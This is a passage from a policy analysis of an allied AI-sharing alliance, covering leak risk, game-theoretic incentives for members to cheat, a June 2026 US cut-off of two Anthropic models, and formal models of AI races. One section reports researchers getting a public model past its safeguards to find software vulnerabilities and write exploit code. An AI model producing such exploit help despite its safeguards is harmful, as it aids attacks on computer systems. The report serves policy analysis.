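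But the leader has leverage too. The owner of the data centre can stop updating the models in it, and the host would probably have to buy replacement chips from the leader's suppliers. A host that seized the building would get the machines, and perhaps the weights on them, but not the staff or the next model. Each side could therefore hurt the other, which may be enough to keep an agreement in place. If AI were improving very quickly, losing updates would hurt the host sooner than losing one site would hurt the leader.

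The data centre's purpose also matters. Carnegie's 100-megawatt example is too small for training at the frontier, so a country with a few such sites could interrupt the use of AI but not its development. Forethought would give allies a stronger position by putting half the project's own compute in their territory. That is far from the present distribution, since all countries other than the United States and China together had only about 11% of advanced AI compute in 2025.

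### Leaks as membership grows

Each new member of a sharing alliance is another possible source of leaks, and a single leak of a model's weights is enough to give outsiders the model. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^*n*, where *n* is the number of members. This is about 17% a year for Forethought's nine founders, and would be about 38% for the 24 signatories Pax Silica had in September. Real members would not be equally careful, so the risk also depends on which countries join. Secrets can also leak through joint work. Bucknall and colleagues warn that partners may learn sensitive national security information, or plant backdoors in systems they build together.

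The United States already treats some of its partners as places from which its technology is likely to leak. On 15 November 2026, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The same day, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced new restrictions that affect all three. American chips bound for Singapore now generally need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this to the risk that the chips might be diverted to someone else. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the sale involves a preapproved organisation. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers in many other allied countries, so they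 face new obstacles to having their chips made unless they get individual approval.

The same rule also covers remote access to chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country as easily as it can buy smuggled chips, so data centres anywhere in the world that provide a significant amount to such companies now need a licence for the American chips they use. An alliance that shared access to its models through an interface would have a similar problem, because an outsider using a member's account could collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them.

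The US has also tried to keep its partners out of rival AI groups. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a leaked State Department letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Such a rule might reduce official contact with China, but it would do nothing about spies or careless companies.

A more promising approach is to give members different things. Paraguay joined Pax Silica in October 2026 and offers hydroelectric power and minerals, as ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026) reports. An American company plans to build a data centre there. None of this requires anyone to send Paraguay weights or training methods. An alliance could have dozens of members for energy and chips, and share its most sensitive technology only within a group as small as Forethought's nine. But the members outside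 that group would be almost as far behind in AI as if they had never joined, and sharing would do little to dissuade them from secretly building their own advanced AI.

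## Why an ally would cheat

Members have different reasons to cheat. A state that leads the alliance, one that trails it and one with no hope of building AGI would each break different rules, and a company might break rules without telling its government.

### Who would be tempted, and to do what

The leader can cheat most easily, by handing over less than it promised. A company in the leading country might give allies the model it released in spring and use a better one for its own research. Allies who had never seen the better model would have nothing to compare theirs with. The leader could also keep its promises for years and leave the agreement shortly before AGI. By then it would have received most of the money, chips and researchers its allies could offer, and it would no longer need them much. The United States did something similar to Britain when it ended their nuclear collaboration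 after the Second World War.

A follower has little worth withholding, so its main temptation is to catch up through a hidden project. It could also save time at a declared site by cutting short the safety tests it had promised to run, which would leave no secret building for inspectors to find. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is mostly about the United States and China, but Miles Brundage's chapter describes a pressure that would also affect allies. Fierce rivalry rewards companies and countries that cut corners on safety and security, and Brundage sees this happening already among AI companies.

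Small members may have no realistic chance of winning a race to AGI, but they can sell what they learn to someone who has one, and they get paid whether or not the buyer ever builds it. American officials already worry about partners with ties to both sides. Kazakhstan's membership of both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation set off "alarm bells in Washington", according to the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), though Reuters does not accuse Kazakhstan of leaking anything.

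Companies complicate this because a government can vouch only for what it knows. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes an American executive order of 2 June 2026 that asks developers to submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Submission is voluntary, and a model kept for internal use would have no release date. The US government could therefore assure its allies in good faith that no such model existed. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* (The Business Times) notes that Trump's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, but a company can build a very capable model without having an incident. Allies who discovered the deception would have to decide whether to punish a government that had also been deceived.

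### When cheating pays

A simple condition covers the hidden project, and with some changes the other cases too. Let *V* be what a member gains by winning alone instead of staying in the alliance, *P* what it loses if its allies catch it, and *q* the chance that its project succeeds before they do. If staying in counts as zero, cheating is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*P* on average. It pays when

*qV* > (1 − *q*)*P*, or equivalently *q* > *P* / (*V* + *P*).

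If *V* = 100 and *P* = 20, cheating is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 20/120, or one in six. All the numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A government that gave its project a 20% chance would expect to gain 20 and lose 16, so it would cheat. At 10%, it would expect to gain 10 and lose 18, so it would stay honest.

| Situation | *V* | *P* | Cheating pays once *q* exceeds |
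|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Sharing halves the gain and doubles the loss | 50 | 40 | 44% |
| The member sees a 20% chance that an ally will win alone | 120 | 20 | 14% |
| It also thinks the alliance may soon collapse | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| It sees a 30% chance of losing control of its own AGI | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Allies would respond only with protests | 100 | 2 | 2% |

Sharing reduces *V* and, because a cheater can lose access to what the others share, increases *P*. But it also raises *q*, since shared methods and weights make a hidden project smaller and faster. If sharing raised the threshold from 17% to 44% but raised a member's chances from 10% to 50%, an honest member would start cheating. An alliance that shares a lot therefore has to inspect more closely than one that shares little.

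If a member fears that an ally will cheat, staying honest is worth less to it. Suppose an ally has a 20% chance of winning alone, in which case the member would lose 100. Staying honest is now worth −20 instead of zero. The member avoids that loss if its own project succeeds first, but still faces the risk if its allies catch it cheating. The gain from winning therefore rises by 20, to 120, and the threshold falls to 14%. If the member also expects the alliance to break up, it has less to lose from expulsion, and the threshold in the table falls to 8%.

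Even an unfounded fear could lead an ally to cheat. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can really do. If two allies wrongly suspected each other of running hidden projects, both could start their own and make the suspicions true. Formal models of technology races describe this kind of spiral in more detail.

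A shorter timeline to AGI mostly raises *q*, because allies have fewer months to notice a project. It can also reduce *P*, because a government that expects to have AGI in one year has little to fear from trade sanctions that take two years to hurt.

The fifth row shows the effect of beliefs about safety. Suppose winning is worth 100 if the winner keeps control of its system and −200 if it loses control. A 30% chance of losing control then cuts *V* to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, and the member needs a 67% chance of success. A hidden project might well be more dangerous than an open one, since its staff couldn't ask outside experts to test the system. But this only deters leaders who take the danger seriously. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies a very large *V*. The same day, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory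 power*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The condition leaves out the possibility that a project fails without anyone noticing. If that harms the member less than exposure would, cheating is more attractive than the condition implies. A government also does not always decide as a single body. An intelligence agency might start a project because it expected to benefit, even if the country as a whole did not. Nobody can measure *V* or *q* well enough to predict what a particular ally would do, so the condition is mainly useful for working out whether a given rule makes cheating more or less tempting.

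### The June 2026 cut-off

The last row of the table describes a leader that can withhold AI openly and expects little more than complaints. The United States came close to this position in June 2026, when a security scare at home led it to cut its allies off from two of the best American models. It broke no promise, because it had no agreement to share them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes most of these events. On Tuesday 9 June, the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing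 and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this finding. About a day later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood the concern to be the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. It later found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Its relations with the government were bad before the order, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March. Rasser thinks an objective observer could suspect personal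 animosity, but argues that the lack of a standard procedure for judging such claims would be a problem even if the technical case was sound.

Allies lost tools they were already using. Before the order, health care, power, water and other organisations in more than 15 countries could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, citing the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among those countries.

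The first European reactions were about independence. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the decision further underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called access to AI capabilities essential, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*. On his way to the G7 summit in Évian, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney concluded that countries need to "build out and diversify", according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

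At the summit, allies mostly asked to regain access. On Monday 15 June several delegations discussed with Lutnick a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen telling the leaders' lunch on 17 June that sharing the best models was in both sides' interest. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. At the same lunch, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that the leaders made no binding commitments. The "trusted partner" plan also ended without an agreement. Clubic points out that Washington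 would have decided who qualified and could have withdrawn the status on its own.

It's unclear whether Britain asked for an exemption. Cybersecitalia's *G7*, citing the New York Post, reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had requested one, and that an American official called exempting even a G7 ally completely illogical. But vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026) notes that Starmer's spokesman told Politico the government had made no such request. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials put the chance of a British exemption at zero.

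American organisations got their access back first. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 companies and institutions in the United States use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address the models' security risks as a reason. The stated reasons did not concern the allies, who had not caused the cut-off and had no say in ending it.

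The United States seems to have faced few consequences for restricting its allies' access to AI. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, even as the White House was restricting their access. The Commerce Department also kept its power to withdraw access again. The loss to American companies may have been larger than any penalty from allies, because foreign customers now had a reason to look for other suppliers.

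The government restricted access again in September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, summarising Politico, reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The institute, one of the world's leading testers of frontier models, had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. An American official partly justified the policy by saying that "they're American companies". The stated aim is to secure American systems first, which is reasonable from Washington's point of view. But for some time the United States would know what a new model could do and its closest ally would not, and a member of an alliance would want to prevent that.

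### Whether democracies cheat less

Supporters of an alliance of democracies can argue that its members would struggle to cheat in secret. Courts can demand documents, journalists publish leaks, officials report wrongdoing, and opposition parties look for scandals to use in elections. These checks lower *q* in the condition.

The events of June offer some support. Anthropic announced the order on the day it arrived. Lutnick's letter was not officially public, but Bloomberg had published its contents by 16 June, four days after he sent it. Rasser also cites a congressional letter to the Commerce Department dated 18 June and a lawsuit that an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, filed on 23 June. More than 120 security specialists signed an open letter of protest. The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and the government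 approved it, so it is not clear that the publicity or the protests ended them. The lawsuit had little chance of producing a ruling before the order ended.

Publicity may have had more effect in September. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, British officials noticed that their institute had not received Mythos 5.1, and some suspected an American request but couldn't confirm it at first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* recounts that Politico then reported the request and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. By 11 October the United States had reversed its position. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, so it is hard to tell how much the publicity contributed.

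Both of these restrictions would have been unusually hard to keep secret because they involved private companies, foreign governments and, in June, hundreds of millions of users who could see that a model had disappeared. A hidden military project could involve far fewer people, who would need security clearances and face prison for talking. Every large democracy runs classified programmes. On 5 June the US president signed a directive to give the most advanced AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where allies could plausibly suspect a hidden project.

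Such programmes can stay secret for a long time. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for more than a decade before Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists the documents in 2013. A comparable programme in a dictatorship might never have come out, but an alliance would need its whistleblower within a year or two, perhaps sooner. A frontier training run is harder to hide than a database of phone calls because it needs far more chips and electricity, so allies wouldn't have to rely on leaks alone.

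Elections also make commitments less stable. Britain changed prime minister between June and September 2026, from Starmer to Andy Burnham. In the United States, the Democrats won a majority in Congress in November. In Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman working on AI legislation, says the government should not have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes partners, and thinks a Democratic majority could change the Trump administration's position. Voters might therefore restore access for allies, but the next election could take it away again. A treaty would be more durable than a policy, but a president can still withdraw from one, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. If AGI were close, a leader could give similar notice and finish building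 it alone, without having to keep anything secret.

### Whether dependent allies would build their own

After the cut-off, some Europeans and Canadians concluded that they needed their own frontier models. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, makes the strongest version of this case in *The Moonshot* (2026). He calls the harm to allies "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy and argues that Washington did not seriously consider the effects on them. An ally has less to bargain with when a government wasn't thinking about it than when that government wants something from it.

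The argument's two premises are that frontier AI will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on the United States for access. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier system, however much it costs. Leicht has been sceptical of both premises, on the grounds that countries a little behind the frontier might do well enough, diplomacy with Washington might work, or a different technical approach might let latecomers catch up. But Leicht now thinks that the evidence increasingly points towards the worst case, and that sceptics have dismissed it too readily.

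No single middle power could afford the project, so it would take a bloc. Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the likeliest members. Britain, Japan and South Korea have talent or chip technology that the bloc would badly want, but they depend on American security guarantees and probably couldn't be relied on to join. The United States could also break up the bloc by bargaining with members one at a time. Leicht doubts, for example, that Britain would refuse an offer of huge data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. A bloc meant to protect its members from an unreliable ally would therefore have the same problem with its own members, and would need a way to bind them, perhaps by making them commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance.

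The Economist took the opposite view in a July editorial, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. It argued that a state-backed attempt to catch up with American frontier models "would be doomed". OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion, it said, and a project that spent much less would not be credible. It added that governments are bad at managing expensive, uncertain research, and gave the example of Quaero, a now largely forgotten rival to Google that France and Germany announced in 2005. The gap in private funding is also wide. In June, France's leading AI company, Mistral, was seeking money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

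The Economist recommended cheaper forms of protection. Countries should build data centres faster, keep the ability to switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and look after any essential technology they already control, such as Dutch lithography machines. They could also offer AI companies sites for data centres in return for a promise of the same models Americans get. That promise would have been worth little in June, since Anthropic had to obey the order, though a host could still have threatened to cut the power.

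The Economist's case is not conclusive on cost alone. The European Union could find $100 billion over several years if its members thought their survival depended on it. Lack of time and experience would be a bigger obstacle. Leicht concedes that Europe has neither a frontier lab nor the compute to train a frontier model, and data centres there take years to build. A project that started from nothing in 2026 would probably still be hiring when the leaders reached AGI, if that happens as soon as Amodei expects.

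If followers have almost no chance of building AGI by themselves, their *q* is close to zero and a hidden project would waste money even if *V* is enormous. The leader is then the member to worry about. But a sharing alliance would improve followers' chances, because they would have its methods, perhaps its weights, and researchers who had worked on the joint project, which are most of what Europe now lacks.

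Allies could also want their own project even if they weren't trying to win. Canada announced a plan in June to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, and Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the latest models would mean. So far governments have had no reason to hide such efforts. Under Forethought's plan, however, a member would need the project's permission for any very large training run. A government that only wanted to protect itself against another cut-off might not get permission, and asking would reveal its plans to the ally it feared might cut it off.

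## When sharing knowledge can prevent a race

A country that leads in AI could try to keep its allies from building their own AGI by sharing enough technology that they no longer want to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar trade, in which nuclear powers helped other states with civilian nuclear energy and those states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) works out when such a trade over AI would hold without anyone to enforce it. The paper was written with rivals such as the United States and China in mind, and some of its results are less encouraging for allies.

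### The bargain

The model has two states, a leader and a follower, and runs over many periods. Each state has a stock of advances in basic AI, and the leader starts *G* advances ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and produces an advance with probability *ν*. An advance beyond what either state already has brings "transformative AI" with probability *θ*. Stafford and Trager use this term for any breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, so AGI would count. Nobody knows beforehand which advance will bring it.

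A state's research can also cause a failure, such as an accident, in which both states lose *λ*. This happens with probability *φ* per period, so each state that does research imposes an expected loss of *λφ* per period on itself and on the other. Adopting an advance that the leader has already tested carries no such risk.

A state gains *α* per period from an advance that only it has. Once both states have it, each gains *α*/2. The first state to reach transformative AI gains *τ* in every later period, and the other loses *κ*. Both states value a payoff in the next period at *δ* times the same payoff now.

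Under the bargain, the follower does no research, and the leader gives it one older advance each time the leader makes a new one. The gap stays at *G*, the follower's stock still grows, and neither state suffers from failures in the follower's laboratories. Under a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger, the deal ends for good and both states go back to racing if the follower does any research or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing.

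The leader does not have to share anything for its last discovery, the one that brings transformative AI, because the game then ends and the follower can no longer demand a share. The bargain therefore gives followers many of the benefits of AI on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself. Forethought's joint project, by contrast, would make every founder a part-owner of the AGI.

### A worked example

Stafford and Trager illustrate the bargain with an example in which research succeeds 40% of the time (*ν* = 0.4) and one new discovery in ten brings transformative AI (*θ* = 0.1). Each state's research causes both states an expected loss of 0.25 per period (*λφ*), and an advance that only one state has is worth 0.9 (*α*). The winner of the race gains 1 per period (*τ*), the loser loses 4 (*κ*), and a payoff in the next period is worth 95% as much as one now (*δ* = 0.95). Both states cooperate when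 the follower is two advances behind. The follower defects when it is one advance behind, and the leader defects when the gap is three or more.

They present this result as a graph, but it is possible to check it by hand. A benefit of *b* in every future period is worth *b*(0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 19*b* now. A shared advance is therefore worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 to the follower, and losing the race costs it 4 × 19 = 76. In each period under the deal, the follower can expect:

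- a gain of 0.36 × 8.55 = 3.08, because the leader has a 36% chance of making an ordinary discovery and sharing an older one
- a loss of 0.04 × 76 = 3.04, because the leader has a 4% chance of reaching transformative AI
- a loss of 0.25 from the leader's failures.

These add up to −0.21. The deal has a 96% chance of surviving each period, so its total value to the follower is −0.21 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4. A total value of zero would mean that nobody did any more research.

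If the follower races instead, the result depends on how far behind it is. Let *F*(*g*) be the value of racing from *g* advances behind. In each period the follower expects 3.42 from its own discoveries, pays 1 for research, loses 0.5 to the two states' failures and loses 3.04 to the chance that the leader wins. The total is −1.12, and then the gap may change:

*F*(*g*) = −1.12 + 0.95 × [0.216 *F*(*g* + 1) + 0.504 *F*(*g*) + 0.24 *F*(*g* − 1)]

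The follower has a 24% chance of making the only discovery and closing the gap by one, while the leader has a 21.6% chance of making the only discovery and widening the gap without ending the race. A tie requires a separate equation because either state could then win with its next discovery. Solving that equation gives *F*(0) = 12.9.

The leader's values come from the same method. Just after a discovery, sharing an older advance reduces the leader's payoff by 8.55 but preserves a deal worth 35.3, for a net value of 26.8. If the leader refuses, a race begins with its lead one advance larger than before.

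| Gap | Follower keeps the deal | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Follower defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader defects |
| 4 | −2.4 | −10.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 | Leader defects |

A follower one step behind has too good a chance of overtaking to give up the race, while a leader three steps ahead is so likely to win that it would rather keep its advances to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on ordinary AI being quite valuable. In this example, a follower with no hope of winning would still do research, because it expects to gain 3.42 per period from its discoveries and they cost it only 1.25. If *α* were below about 0.33, a distant follower would give up even if the leader shared nothing. Between 0.33 and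 0.5, the leader would share even with a very distant follower, because it would lose more from that follower's failures than from sharing. If *α* is too high, sharing can't prevent a race at any gap.

The example also assumes that AGI is some way off. Transformative AI is on average ten discoveries away, so the follower can expect nine shared advances before it loses. Raising *θ* to 0.3 cuts the average to between three and four discoveries. No gap then sustains sharing, because the follower would race unless it was at least five advances behind, while the leader would stop sharing once it was four ahead. The model holds *θ* fixed, but real states would probably see AGI getting closer. A sharing deal might therefore work for years and then fail shortly before AGI, when the alliance needed it most. If both sides expected this, they might not keep to the deal even in the early years.

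### Why money may not work

The leader could instead pay the follower to stay out of the race, but then each new discovery would widen the gap. Eventually the follower would be too far behind to pose a threat, and the leader could stop paying. Expecting this, the follower would start racing shortly before that point. The leader would expect that too and stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning can undo the deal back to the first payment. If the leader made a single large payment, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Sharing advances keeps the gap constant, so the follower's threat to re-enter the race remains as credible as it was at the start.

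Money can sometimes prevent a race. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last so long that the follower prefers to keep collecting them, and Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only money works. Sharing does better when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Advances are coming quickly in 2026, but AGI may not be far away.

Stafford and Trager briefly mention that a leader could also let the follower use its technology through an interface. Such access would probably work more like money than like shared knowledge. The follower would get useful services but learn little about building a frontier model, so its threat to race would weaken over time. The leader could then withdraw access more easily, as the United States did in June 2026. A follower that wants a lasting bargain should therefore ask for methods rather than access, although methods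 would also make it easier to run a hidden project.

### When one side cannot see the other

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also test two versions in which one state cannot see what the other is doing.

In the first, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's advances. The leader can detect this only if the follower uses its secret discoveries or has a failure. For some parameter values the follower would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would never agree to share. For others they can still reach a deal, for instance when transformative AI is many periods away or when failures are likely or very damaging. Some followers would not cheat even if they could never be caught, to save the cost of research.

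This is encouraging, but allies shouldn't rely on it. A secret AI project could fail many times without outsiders noticing, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that small secret tests would probably be less risky than they assume. Cheating is also most attractive when AGI is close.

In the second version, the follower cannot tell when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader shares one advance on a fixed schedule. The size of the gap then depends partly on chance. Suppose the leader shares every three periods and has a 40% chance of a discovery in each. Over three periods, it has a 22% chance of finding nothing, which narrows the gap, and a 35% chance of finding two or more advances, which widens it. If the gap closes completely, the leader has nothing to share, and the follower cannot tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can still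 hold when discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and few of them lead to transformative AI.

Each version assumes that only one side has trouble observing the other, but in an alliance both sides may have that trouble. Stafford and Trager think a leader that hides advances does limited harm, because it cannot profit from them commercially and the follower has already given up on winning. That argument is less convincing now that a leader could use a hidden model for its own research. Stafford and Trager themselves conclude that in practice states will often need a way to detect large-scale cheating.

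### What changes between friends

If a friend reaches AGI first, the loser should suffer less, so *κ* should be smaller between allies. Stafford and Trager repeat their example with *κ* = 1 instead of 4. The follower then cooperates whatever the size of the gap, because it can tolerate the leader winning and would rather be given the technology. But the leader never cooperates, because it no longer fears being overtaken enough to share, so the two race.

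Solving the model for other values of *κ* shows that the leader shares and the follower holds back only within a narrow range. At a gap of two, the leader shares only if *κ* is at least 3.0, and the follower holds back only if it is at most 5.8. At a gap of one, *κ* has to be between 1.8 and 2.1. If *κ* is below 1.8, the leader won't share with anyone.

The model gives both states the same *κ*, but real allies could differ. Each state's decision depends on what it would itself lose. If the leader has a *κ* of 4 and the follower a *κ* of 1, the bargain holds at gaps of one and two. This might describe an alliance where the United States dreads losing first place even to an ally, while Canada or Japan can accept an American lead. The United States would then share because it feared being overtaken, and an ally would remove that fear by giving up all serious capacity to build AI.

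It may also be too pessimistic to assume that friends divide the benefits of each advance like competitors. In the example, the leader loses 0.45 per period by sharing an advance. Among allies, it would recover part of that loss through trade or a stronger joint defence. If its net loss were no more than 0.25, the expected harm from the follower's own research, the leader would share at any gap, even with *κ* = 1. An alliance might therefore get its leader to share more by making shared technology profitable for it than by appealing to friendship.

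Friendship may also help by affecting what each state expects of the other. Even where a sharing deal is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by stopping alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for a similar reason. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Allies with a long record of keeping agreements have more reason to expect cooperation from each other.

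### What happens when members learn who is ahead

Inspectors looking for a hidden project may also find out how advanced each member's AI is. Researchers have used several models to examine whether this knowledge makes a race safer when no agreement restrains it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

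With two teams and *μ* = 1.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but it requires states not to know their own capabilities. Inspection would move members from the second column of percentages to the third, which slightly raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between friends. When capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, undercutting the stronger team on safety is no longer worthwhile for the weaker one. If enmity is 0.25, a lead of 0.25 is enough for complete safety, but if enmity is 1, the lead would have to be 1.

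In this model the team with the better score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose performance is better by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* = 1, 65% if *m* = 6 and 88% if *m* = 20.

The paper finds that revealing capabilities reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners won't help. But states that turn out to be close cut safety sharply to get ahead. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, making capabilities public is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

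Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but gave no proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had only four, yet it built more than a thousand by 1965. Credible disclosure of the real number might have prevented some of this buildup. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the other effect. It showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind in space, which led them to hurry.

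Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as they near the end. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States and Britain were much more confident that a large effort would succeed. If AGI follows the same pattern, telling members who is ahead would be calming at first but could become dangerous in the last year or two.

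Low enmity between competitors also helps. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also expect democracies to be more careful when racing each other, if democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines how states choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A state that trails the leader cuts corners on safety when it would hate to lose and its inferior version still has a decent chance of winning. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely. A state that is hopelessly behind, or doesn't much mind if the leader wins, is more likely to wait.

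Their formulas also give conditions under which nobody takes any risk. In one example, a version that a state understands well has a 1% chance of causing disaster, and a follower's crude attempt has a 12% chance of ending the race, through victory or disaster. Both states would then wait for a completely safe version if enmity was below about 0.17, on a scale where 1 makes losing as bad as a disaster. Close allies might meet that condition if they trusted the winner not to dominate them, but some would have less reason for that trust after the American cut-off in June.

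Even safety research can make a disaster more likely between friendly states. In an example with enmity at 0.3, when one state is ahead of the other, both hold back their most powerful version as long as it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Safety research that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that small safety improvements are more likely to have this effect when enmity is low, because friendly states were already being cautious. An alliance that shares safety research would do well to agree on when members may deploy a system, instead of leaving each to decide when it is safe enough.

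These models suggest that inspectors should be careful about what they report, especially near the end of a race. They could tell members whether everyone is following the rules without saying who is ahead. But the sharing bargain works only when the gap between members is within a certain range, so members would need some idea of where they stand. Inspectors might confirm that the gap is within an agreed range without giving details.

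### How soon hidden progress must come to light

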